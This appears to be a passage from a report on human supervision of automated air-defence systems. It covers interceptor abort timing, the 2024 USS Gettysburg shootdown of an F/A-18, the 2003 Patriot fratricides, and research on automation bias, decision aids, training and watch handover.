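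The hardest case is a change of firing mode while an officer is making a decision. Suppose the officer is examining a doubtful track and believes that the battery will hold fire until somebody approves the shot. If the mode then switches to automatic, the officer's silence permits the shot instead of preventing it. The system could avoid this by keeping the old rule for any track that a person has already opened for review, until that person releases it or a deadline passes, but this would delay the response to some real threats.

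## Monitoring the interceptor and judging the result

The crew can sometimes still affect a shot after giving the order to fire. An interceptor takes seconds or minutes to reach its target, and for much of that time it may depend on the ship or battery that launched it. If new evidence about the target arrives during the flight, someone has to notice it, decide whether it is strong enough to justify stopping the shot, and if so, stop it in time.

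### From the fire command to the intercept

After launch, the ship or battery sends the interceptor course corrections as the radar refines the target's track. Near the target, the interceptor's own seeker has to find the object.

Seekers differ in how much outside support they need. Most versions of the US Navy's SM-2 have a semi-active seeker, which depends on the defender's radar beam reflecting off the target, as the seekers of older Patriot interceptors do. PAC-3 has an active seeker, which carries its own radar transmitter, so it can finish the attack without outside support.

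| Stage | What guides the interceptor | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Before ignition | Nothing yet | Cancelling the fire command |
| Middle of the flight | Corrections from the ship or battery | A command to self-destruct or turn away, if the design has one |
| Final approach, semi-active seeker | The reflected beam | The same command, or switching off the beam |
| Final approach, active seeker | The interceptor's own radar | The command, if the interceptor can still receive it |

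Some interceptors depend heavily on support from the ship that launched them. According to Business Insider, a German warship mistakenly targeted a US MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea in February 2024, and its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. Cutting off support is a poor way to abort an interceptor with an active seeker, because without that support it may fly on to the target's last predicted position and search there.

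The deadline for an abort comes before the intercept. For example, an interceptor flying at 1 km/s will meet an approaching aircraft 15 km from the launcher, 15 seconds after launch. The aircraft flies at 250 m/s, so the two close at 1.25 km/s. If the interceptor has to explode at least 1 km short of the aircraft, and the abort command takes a second to work, the last moment to send it is about 13 seconds after launch. An operator who needs five seconds to notice new evidence and act on it must receive that evidence within about eight seconds of launch.

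### Why the seeker may find something else

The officer approves a shot at a track, but the interceptor's seeker detects only echoes or heat and has no access to the reasons for the approval. A seeker beam 3 degrees wide covers a circle about 520 m across at 10 km. If the track is coasting or has merged with another, the radar's estimate of the target's position could be 400 m off to one side. The target would then be outside the circle, and another aircraft may be inside it. The PAC-3 that killed a US Navy pilot in 2003 may have found his F/A-18 this way, after the system launched the missile at a false track.

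If an interceptor sends back its seeker data, the software can compare the position of the object the seeker has found with that of the approved track, so the crew can check whether the interceptor is pursuing the right target. If the two positions are 600 m apart and their combined uncertainty is 100 m, the interceptor is probably pursuing something else. The screen should then draw a line from the interceptor to the object it is pursuing and a broken line to the one the officer approved. If the interceptor sends nothing back, the screen should show "target not confirmed".

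### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg commanded air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On the evening of the 21st, the carrier launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The carrier's strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

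The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out. Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning the strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that watch team members in the ship's combat information centre did not understand how the aircraft would return. The group had also switched some strike jets to air defence during the night, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Observers on the ship came to believe that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

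The jets returned as a new watch was taking over. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that the ship's helicopter could land. The ship's IFF and the radar on the E-2D surveillance aircraft overhead were both malfunctioning. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share tracks and their own positions, had been down for about three hours that evening and had failed repeatedly in the days before.

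Two F/A-18F fighters approaching the carrier appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The ship fired an SM-2 at the first jet at about 23:25 UTC. The jet's two-man crew watched the missile climb and assumed that it was meant for a drone. Then it changed course towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025) reports that the cruiser fired at the second jet 92 seconds later. The second crew had seen the first explosion and tried to outrun the missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and exploded in the water. The cruiser was preparing to fire at a third jet when someone on board yelled "abort".

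Marine Corps Times gives the fullest account of events on the strike group's side. At 23:25 the group's staff lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who follows the fighting on the admiral's behalf, could have ordered the cruiser to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire, but gave no such order for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The second launch came within that time.

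Accounts differ on whether the ship stopped the second missile. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025), an Associated Press report, says that the ship did so shortly before impact, and The Washington Times (2025) writes that the missile "deactivated". Neither explains how. Days after the incident, Fox News had reported that the Navy was examining whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance. The jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out, but this is weak evidence of a shutdown, because such missiles normally coast for part of their flight. The missile missed by about 100 feet (30 metres) without exploding near the jet, which would fit a deliberate shutdown, a faulty fuse or a successful escape. The case is therefore only suggestive evidence that an in-flight abort can save an aircraft.

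### Equipment, displays, crew and command

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up until someone acts. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the IFF and radar malfunctions. The investigation itself describes the ship's IFF as deficient and its Link 16 as noticeably degraded, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A Navy official said the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

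Some of the IFF faults had the same effect as display faults. The system sometimes showed old IFF data, failed to show replies in Mode 5 (the newer encrypted mode), or did not match replies to tracks shared by other ships. The operators who had just taken over did not know that IFF was not working, so an "unknown" jet looked to them like an aircraft that had failed to answer, when the ship may have been unable to receive or display its answer. A status line reading "IFF unreliable", with the time of the last good reply from any aircraft, would have shown them that the missing identification was nearly worthless as evidence.

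Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes further display faults in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote in early 2025, before the investigation came out, and relied on people he does not name, so his details are less certain. According to Eyer, one operator got a valid encrypted reply from the first jet. The ship then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter, and when it detected the jet again, somebody labelled it a hostile missile. If that is right, the crew lost the evidence that the jet was friendly when they lost its track. A display that labelled the new track "possibly the friendly aircraft last seen here four minutes ago" would have preserved that evidence.

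Eyer also reports that another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to enter this, but the message stuck in the computer. The operator apparently had no sign that it had not gone through. Before firing, Aegis queries the target by encrypted IFF and will not fire if it gets a valid reply. But Eyer writes that encrypted IFF messages also stuck, so this last check probably depended on the same faulty software as the label it was meant to check.

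The crew made errors that no equipment fault excuses. Key people did not follow the identification procedures, and calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Some of the crew had been on watch for more than nine hours. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation as finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. But that finding is about the group as a whole. If Eyer is right, one person had an IFF reply, another had the radar emissions, and people on the carrier knew the jet was theirs. The captain had none of this in front of him. Investigators judged his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also wrote that his team could not help him regain an understanding of the situation.

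Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's data. That criticism is fair for those who knew about the weeks of IFF and Link 16 failures, but harder to apply to operators who had just arrived and had not been told about them.

Commanders had created much of the risk earlier. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and their planned ten-day exercise had shrunk to two days. The strike group had left the known IFF failures essentially unaddressed. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk.

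The five minutes of silence were also a command failure, and the Navy's way of delegating made them more dangerous. Eyer explains that the admiral exercises "command by negation", under which the cruiser acts on its own authority unless the admiral or the battle watch captain overrules it. This resembles automatic mode at a higher level of command, because firing continues unless someone intervenes. Investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. A commander who can only veto needs an alert when a veto may be urgent. On the carrier, the first warning came from a lawyer who happened to notice the colour of a track.

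### Showing a change of identity after launch

Once an interceptor is in the air, any new sign that its target is friendly should raise an alert on every console that can abort the intercept, including the one at higher headquarters. The alert should show the target's identity when the engagement was approved, its current identity, the new evidence and the seconds left to abort. Ships and batteries rarely have more than a few interceptors in flight at once, so even an alert for every change would not overload the crew.

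The software should make this comparison across units. If the carrier's display shows a track as friendly and the cruiser's shows it as a missile, both crews need to see the conflict, preferably before launch. When the data link is down, an operator must be able to enter a spoken warning such as "Stop shooting at us" and attach it to all current engagements, because the caller may not know which track number the ship has given them.

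A list of friendly aircraft still in the air would be easy to add. The carrier's crew knows how many aircraft it has launched and recovered, and can pass on both numbers by voice. If Gettysburg's screen had shown even one aircraft still to land, it would have contradicted the belief that they were all back.

### Hold fire, cease fire and abort

The usual American terms for stopping a shot are easy to confuse under stress. After "cease fire", a unit launches nothing more, but interceptors already in flight continue. After "hold fire", the emergency order, the unit must also stop interceptors in flight if it can. In this report, an "abort" stops a single engagement.

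| Control | New launches | Interceptors in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Cease fire | None at any target | Continue |
| Hold fire | None at any target | Stop all of them, if possible |
| Abort | None at the selected target | Stop all that are pursuing it, if possible |

Each button should show its effect as well as its name, for example "HOLD FIRE: stops 2 in flight". All three must be within immediate reach, with no menu or confirmation prompt. An accidental press of "cease fire" causes a short delay, and the crew can reverse it. The other two can destroy an interceptor, so a guard over each is reasonable if an operator can lift it and press the button in one movement.

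An abort must also block further shots at the target. Otherwise, software in automatic mode might launch a second interceptor at the same track moments after the crew stops the first.

The system has to acknowledge an abort order in stages: received, sent to the interceptor, confirmed by the interceptor. If the screen shows only "abort", the operator may turn to another problem while the missile flies on. If no confirmation arrives, the crew can still try switching off the beam or warning the aircraft by radio. Likewise, when a headquarters orders a halt by voice, its display should keep the order open until the ship reports having carried it out.

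In the 15-second example above, a warning relayed from a pilot through the carrier and the cruiser's captain to an operator would probably come too late to stop the first interceptor. It would have had a good chance of stopping a second one 92 seconds later. A crew should therefore cease fire at the first credible report of friendly aircraft under attack, even while it is still deciding whether to abort a particular missile.

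### When aborting is the mistake

The warning may be wrong and the target may be a missile after all. If there is no time for another shot, the crew has to weigh the risk of hitting the wrong target against the risk of letting a missile through. The choice between operator approval and automatic fire involves the same trade-off.

Suppose again that a missile that gets through would kill 28 people. The interceptor's reliability does not affect the comparison between the two harms, because both depend equally on whether it would have hit. If there is time for one more shot, with a 0.7 chance of success, the expected harm from a mistaken abort falls to 30 per cent of what it would otherwise be, provided that the crew can identify the target before firing again.

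| What the target would be if it is friendly | Abort above this chance, no time for another shot | Abort above this chance, time for one more |
|---|---|---|
| Two-seat fighter | 93% | 81% |
| Airliner with 290 people | 9% | 3% |

If only deaths are counted, a crew should let a shot at a suspected missile continue unless they are almost sure that the target is a friendly fighter. A radio call from a pilot under fire may be enough to make them that sure, but a single unencrypted IFF reply is not. Software should not abort automatically on such weak evidence, because an enemy who learned what triggered an abort could imitate it and make the defence destroy its own interceptors.

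The numbers also show that the abort display needs to indicate whether there is time for another shot, as well as a countdown. An officer who can see that there is time needs less evidence to justify an abort.

### Hit, miss or unknown

When the interceptor reaches its target, the crew has to judge the result from indirect signs, all of which can mislead.

| Sign of a hit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
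| The target's track ends | The radar may have lost the object, or there may never have been one |
| The track splits into pieces | The warhead may be one of the pieces |
| A sensor detects an explosion | The interceptor may have exploded without doing enough damage |
| The interceptor reports a close pass | It measures the distance to the object it pursued, which may be the wrong one |
| The object slows down or tumbles | This takes time to show, and a damaged missile may still carry a live warhead |

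When an interceptor explodes beside a track and the track then disappears, the intercept looks successful even if there was nothing to hit. For example, an Army article still counts a false target at Dhahran as a destroyed Scud.

Debris causes the opposite error. When an interceptor breaks up a ballistic missile travelling at 1.5 km/s, the pieces keep most of their speed and continue towards the same area, so the radar may show several new tracks where there was one. Firing at all of them could use up a battery's interceptors on debris. Waiting for the light pieces to slow down helps to pick out a surviving warhead, but uses time that a second shot would need.

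Suppose an interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, and the software reports a hit after 95 per cent of real hits and 20 per cent of misses. Out of 1,000 shots, it would report 665 real hits and 60 false ones. After a reported hit, there is still about an 8 per cent chance that the threat survived. If the crew fires a second interceptor only after a reported miss, the threat gets through 13 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent if the assessment were perfect.

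Firing again after a reported hit would catch some of those survivors. But if the threat has only an 8 per cent chance of having survived, the second interceptor is about a twelfth as useful as it would be against a later, equally dangerous threat that would otherwise face no interceptor. A crew should probably fire again if its launchers are full and there is no sign of another attack, but probably not if it has two interceptors left.

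The display should report "hit", "miss" or "unknown" and give the reason, such as "Hit: track broke into four pieces, all slowing" or "Unknown: radar lost the target two seconds before intercept". The "unknown" option is needed because software that must choose between "hit" and "miss" will turn missing data into a false hit or a wasted shot. The display should also show how long the crew can wait for better evidence before it is too late for a second shot.

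### Two interceptors with the same fault

Crews often launch two interceptors at once to avoid depending on this judgement. If each of n independent shots succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or 0.91 for two shots with p at 0.7. But two interceptors from the same battery usually rely on the same radar, track and software, so one fault can make both miss. If such a fault occurs in 10 per cent of engagements, and a single shot still succeeds 70 per cent of the time overall, then two otherwise independent shots have about a 0.86 chance of at least one success.

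| Interceptors fired | Success if shots are independent | Success with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 86% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90% |

With the shared fault, firing more interceptors cannot raise the chance of success above 90 per cent. After two misses in the same engagement, the software should compare how the interceptors missed. If both passed on the same side of the target, the screen should suggest a track from another radar or a different type of interceptor before a third identical shot.

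The formula also applies when interceptors are fired at a friendly aircraft by mistake. Two interceptors have a 91 per cent chance of destroying it, so an abort command has to reach both.

Separate engagements can also share a fault. The failures that left the first F/A-18 unidentified probably affected the second and third as well, so the three apparent missiles were not independent evidence of an attack. If a crew learns that one target may have been friendly, the software should immediately find every other engagement that relies on the same kind of evidence and suspend any launch until an operator has reviewed it. Gettysburg's crew had 92 seconds in which such a warning could have stopped the second launch.

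## What experiments and Patriot crews show about reliance on automation

A warning that a target may be friendly helps only if someone on the crew is prepared to believe it over the label on the screen. Automation bias, which is unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports or recommends, makes that less likely. Kahn and colleagues, citing the engineer Mary Cummings, describe two kinds of error it causes. In an error of omission, operators do nothing about a threat, such as an approaching drone, because the software did not alert them. In an error of commission, they follow the software when it is wrong, for example by firing at an airliner that the screen shows as a missile.

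### How Patriot crews came to trust the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft the year before. He was worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Boards of inquiry had already examined the incidents in detail, but Vane wanted to know how air defence had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable.

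Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes what became the Patriot Vigilance project. The team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. It traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier, when designers automated Patriot's functions without due regard for the people who would supervise them. The crew got whatever tasks the software could not handle, and nobody paid much attention to what those tasks were, whether a person could do them, or how to train someone for them.

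A series of tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers kept looking for technical fixes but did not fully solve the problem, and the warnings were never incorporated into the crews' training or procedures. After the 1991 Gulf War, units came to value quick reactions and unquestioning trust in the system. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions at the batteries and the battalion. Hawley argues that the crews in 2003 did what the Army had taught them to do. The Army had assumed that operators would make up for the known classification errors, but it never tested whether they could.

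Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that war hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. With so few engagements, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The rate also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 90 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2 per cent of engagements. The share of wrong labels that crews caught would be a better measure of automation bias, but nobody has published that figure.

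The project studied two failures after they had happened, so it cannot show which cause mattered most. Crews with the same training and culture also carried out the nine engagements of real missiles. But Hawley had described the dangers before the failures, in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's own investigation later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

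### The errors came back in tests

The Army responded with new software and an experimental command post called the Fire Coordination Center. The new post resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis ship, and it was a candidate to take over the decision to fire from the small crew in the battery's van. More people with a better picture might catch more errors, but only if they could decide in time. (Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado shootdown at under ten seconds, much less than the minute in other accounts.)

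The researchers followed the preparations for a 2006 operational test of both changes. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required performance. Hawley reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. Tracks disappeared or merged wrongly, and units lost their network links. Army evaluators concluded that training to the Army's standard did not adequately prepare operators for the new software. The request to release the software mostly left out this problem.

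These results show that new software had not removed the errors. They are poor evidence about the new command post, since badly prepared crews might fail with any design.

Hawley also reviewed some 20 years of human-factors reports on Patriot. Many of the problems seen in 2003 had begun to appear in earlier tests, but they were usually dismissed as training issues to be fixed later, and most of the time nobody fixed them. Evaluators had also relied heavily on interviews and questionnaires, and questionnaires are a weak way to find such problems because an operator who doesn't understand a new function may not know what is missing.

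According to Hawley, by 2017 the Army had accepted that the system is not always right and had added oversight to the decision to fire. Training included cases like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and people still left their posts before they became truly proficient. The same sort of errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no rates, so the errors may have become rarer. Their tendency to occur off-script suggests that crews had learned the particular cases better than they had learned to question a classification.

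### Is the Navy's way safer?

Aegis and Patriot have similar automatic functions, but the Army tended to rely on the computer and the Navy on its sailors, so comparing them offers a rough natural experiment. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 Patriot incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong track, while the crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, went against a computer that was right. They conclude that both approaches carry risks.

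The comparison is weak as an experiment. Ships and batteries differ in crew size, weapons and the traffic around them, and a handful of shootdowns over 15 years is too few to estimate an error rate for either service. The contrast has also weakened since the Gettysburg shootdown, after which investigators criticised Navy personnel for relying too much on the ship's data.

Making operators more sceptical does little good by itself. Suppose software labels 950 of 1,000 tracks correctly. An operator who overrides 100 labels at random will correct about 5 mistakes and introduce about 95. To do better than the software, the operator has to know which labels to doubt, and that takes evidence on the screen and the knowledge to interpret it.

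### The Navy's experiment with expert teams

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that in the programme's simulations, experienced teams using ordinary displays confused track 7003 with 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and held on to their first assessment of a track after the evidence had changed.

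The programme built a decision aid for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting. The aid used data the ship already had. One panel plotted a track's height and distance over time, and another showed which planned responses were due and which the crew had already taken. A third, called "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against the aid's threat assessment, along with the assumptions a person would have to accept to believe it. The designers left as much of the decision-making as possible to the officers.

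Eight expert teams tested an early version of the aid. Each team ran two peacekeeping scenarios with its usual displays and two with the aid added, in a balanced order. All the scenarios were crowded with ambiguous tracks. A separate group of experts judged which tracks mattered and whether the teams acted in time.

| What the researchers measured | Result with the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks identified early and midway | Significantly more |
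| Critical tracks identified late | About the same |
| Timely defence against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings sent, and tracks illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Officers' rating of usefulness | 5.97 out of 7 |

Most of the effect sizes appear only in charts. For the spoken exchanges, Morrison and colleagues give a t-value of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 pairs of runs. Dividing 2.16 by the square root of 16 gives a standardised effect of about 0.54, usually called medium. But the 16 pairs came from only eight teams, and if pairs from the same team resemble each other, the result is less certain than it would be with 16 independent pairs.

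The study is good evidence that trained officers notice threats sooner when they can see a track's history and the evidence about it. It is much weaker evidence about automation bias, because Morrison and colleagues report no trials in which the aid was deliberately wrong. They also could not separate the effects of the individual panels. One panel, which used coloured squares to show how well a track matched known threats, was dropped because the officers disliked it and did not use it as intended. The officers also asked to be able to override the aid's priorities and threat assessments.

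In a final experiment, described in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight six-person teams on standard displays with eight that also had the aid and about five and a half hours of extra training. A later analysis found that the combination improved decisions. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the aid, because the second group also received the training and attended for two days instead of one. Five teams had tried the aid without the training, but only in a pilot.

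### When the aid is wrong

An average score can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose an aid identifies 950 of 1,000 tracks correctly, and designers try it with two displays. One recommends an action and the other only shows what the aid has detected. The numbers are invented:

| Display | Operator errors when the aid is right (950 tracks) | Operator errors when the aid is wrong (50 tracks) | Total |
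|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 19 | 35 | 54 |
| Status only | 57 | 15 | 72 |

Operators who see the recommendation make 18 fewer errors overall, but they make 20 more by following the aid when it fails. If those errors are friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, a designer might reasonably choose the display without the recommendation, despite its worse average. An experiment therefore has to report errors when the aid works separately from errors when it fails.

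In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them in a simulated air-defence task. A decision aid gave some participants information about an aircraft's status, some a recommendation and some both. When the aid was wrong, performance declined least among those who had seen only the status information.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants chose targets with the help of an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. When it was right, they decided faster than without it. When the more reliable version was wrong, their accuracy fell more with three forms of recommendation than with a display that only organised the information. When the less reliable version was wrong,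 accuracy fell with both types of help.

An earlier experiment by the same three researchers suggests why. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) report that people whose aid offered them choices checked the underlying information less carefully. They also warn that the more reliable an aid is, the more harm it does when it fails.

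If that is right, laboratory results probably understate the problem for missile crews. People using an aid that is wrong in one trial out of five regularly see that it can fail. In Iraq in 2003, about 60 Patriot batteries made 11 engagements in 30 days, or about one for every 160 days a battery spent in the field. A crew could serve a whole tour without seeing the computer propose a shot, let alone a wrong one. Experimenters can hardly reproduce this, because they would need months of simulation to observe a single failure.

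At the other extreme, Hawley and colleagues cite research in which aids that were right less than 75 per cent of the time were worse than no aid. That figure is difficult to apply to identification. In the earlier example, the software labelled 99 per cent of objects correctly, but on an ordinary day only about 9 per cent of its "hostile" labels were right. An operator who knew only the 99 per cent figure would trust a "hostile" label far too much.

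Telling people how reliable an aid is can help if they get the right figure. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 participants an aid that could recognise a friendly transponder but otherwise returned "unknown". An "unknown" could therefore be an enemy, a neutral or a friend with broken equipment, much like an aircraft that does not respond to IFF. The half who were told how reliable the aid was matched their willingness to shoot more closely to its actual reliability. The participants were not missile crews and the task was identification in ground combat, but the result directly supports displaying a tested reliability figure.

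A single figure for the whole system would still be too crude. Hawley and colleagues recommend that crews learn to trust the automation in some situations and check it in others. For Patriot, that might mean relying on the label for an object that falls from high altitude on a steep arc, and checking it for one that descends at an aircraft's speed near a friendly runway. This would first require testing rigorous enough to find out where the software fails. Hawley and colleagues doubt that even well-prepared operators can always tell these situations apart in time.

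### Explanations can make a wrong label more convincing

Explaining the software's recommendations may not help operators reject the bad ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people doing text-based tasks more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

The same could happen in air defence. An accurate explanation of why the system labelled the Tornado a missile would have read "descending towards this battery, no IFF reply". Both statements were true, and they would have made the crew more confident because neither gave them a reason to doubt the label.

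The "basis for assessment" panel did include evidence against the label. The Navy officers rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but no one measured whether they rejected more wrong assessments when they had it. They made more use of the panels they could read at a glance, perhaps because commanders usually assess a situation by matching events to something familiar. In an earlier analysis, commanders did this in 87 per cent of the exchanges they used to assess a situation and built up a new explanation in only 12 per cent. A panel of arguments is therefore likely to matter in a few ambiguous cases, provided there is time to read it.

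A proper test would measure how often operators accept right and wrong labels, with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises acceptance of right labels from 90 to 96 per cent and of wrong labels from 40 to 46 per cent, it has only made operators more likely to accept any label. The explanation works if operators accept fewer wrong labels and just as many right ones.

Trials of newer AI advisers need the same test. In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH, in which battle managers work with AI software. After the second experiment, the Air Force reported that the software had produced recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times as many options as teams without it. The participants were professionals, which makes the trials more realistic than most laboratory studies, but those two figures measure only speed and quantity. If a human team comes up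 with 3 options and the software with 90, an officer who spends ten seconds on each needs 15 minutes to read the software's list. In practice the officer will look at only the top few, so safety depends on how often a bad option ranks among them and how often the officer rejects it.

### Expertise takes longer than the Army allowed

An operator who is to catch a wrong label in ten seconds has to recognise that something is odd about it, and no display can supply that recognition. Hawley and colleagues compared how long different organisations took to prepare people for this sort of work in the mid-2000s:

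| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| US air traffic controller, en route centre | 28 to 40 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |

The longer figures include supervised work in the unit. For US enlisted operators, more than half of the initial course covered maintenance, which left only about two months of classroom and simulator time on the air battle. Israeli crews also had to pass regular practical exams and came off alert duty if they failed.

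Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for any of the four groups, so the table does not show that longer training prevents shootdowns. They also say that neither benchmark is necessarily right. The comparison is still worth taking seriously, because research on expertise suggests that a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years full time. More hours of the old drills would not have been enough, because the practice has to include coaching and feedback on why a decision was good or bad.

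Training also has to include misleading cases. After 2003 the Army made a change similar to the obvious one, which was to add a false missile track and an aircraft with failed IFF to the scenarios. Hawley and colleagues had warned that such surprises soon become routine. A crew that has seen the same false track six times has learned to recognise that particular track, so trainers would need to keep changing the cause, for instance from interference to swapped labels to a misaligned radar.

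Some of the strange-looking tracks in training should be real missiles, or crews will learn that holding fire is always the right answer there. Suppose an exercise labels 20 tracks hostile and 4 of the labels are wrong. A crew that rejects all 4 but also rejects 8 of the 16 real threats would look excellent if instructors scored only the wrong labels. Instructors should score how the crew handles both wrong labels and real threats, and discuss what the crew looked at before each decision.

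Operators may also benefit from learning the job with less automation first. Software that filters information can keep beginners from seeing the patterns that experts use, and an operator who has never identified a track by hand has little to compare the computer's answer with. Hawley and colleagues treat this as an open research question.

### What Patriot soldiers think the problem is

For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. Each soldier ranked eight problems by how much they could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, 6.9, and automation bias had the second lowest, 3.0.

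The soldiers said their training had stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply give in to the computer. That may be true, and it would be a real change since 2003, but people who over-trust a system have difficulty noticing it. The warrant officers, the technical specialists, tended to worry more about automation bias than the others did, although the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

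The two rankings are also related, because an operator who doesn't know how a radar setting or a maintenance fault affects the picture has no reason to question a label that the fault has produced. Drzymala and colleagues found that automation bias can result from such gaps in knowledge, even in operators who follow every procedure. They recommend teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, as well as which switches to press, and measuring skills such as situation awareness directly. At present an evaluation may record only whether the crew destroyed the missile and spared the friendly aircraft, both of which can happen by luck.

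Vigilance is harder to teach. Patriot operators work periods of 12 to 24 hours in the field, and exercises at home rarely last that long. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts it is reasonable to expect reliable supervision from people in that position. A safe design would therefore assume that the operator has not been watching closely. When the software proposes a target, the console should show the track's recent history as if the operator had just walked in.

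### Handing over the watch

Sometimes the operator really has just walked in, like those on Gettysburg who did not know that the ship's IFF was unreliable.

When the watch changes, the incoming operator tends to see how a track is labelled but not learn the reasons to doubt that label. The symbol for track 14 stays on the screen, but only the outgoing operator remembers that it replied to IFF an hour ago and then went silent. Drzymala and colleagues also found that operators who are poorly briefed on the threat understand the situation less well, which makes them more likely to assume that the system is correct.

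Going through everything would take too long. With 30 tracks at ten seconds each, the briefing would last five minutes, and the situation might change before it ended. The software could instead prepare a list of exceptions:

| Item for the new watch | Example |
|---|---|
| Equipment that cannot be trusted | IFF replies missing or late since 19:40 |
| Tracks that somebody doubts, and why | Track 14: friendly reply at 20:05, none since |
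| Friendly aircraft still to return | Five, expected from the south |
| Modes and permissions in force | Automatic for ballistic missiles until 22:00 |

The incoming operator should then explain the doubtful tracks back to the outgoing one, since a nod does not show understanding. It would also help to replace operators one at a time, so that someone at the consoles always remembers the last half-hour. If a threat appears during the handover, the outgoing crew should keep control of the engagement until it is over.

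Crews can practise this. According to Johnston and colleagues, teams training in the last TADMUS experiment held structured briefings before each scenario, then replayed the difficult moments on the decision aid. Everyone could see what the captain's screen had shown, so they learned what information the captain needed from them.

### Giving work back to the crew

With adaptive automation, software takes on more of the work when people are overloaded and returns some of it when they have time. For example, a missile-defence crew could identify aircraft themselves during quiet periods, and the software could take over that task during a raid.

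The best argument for temporarily handing a task back to the operator is that doing it by hand seems to make people better at supervising it. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulator while software monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, participants were poor at noticing when the software failed. Some of them then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the software took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never done the monitoring themselves.

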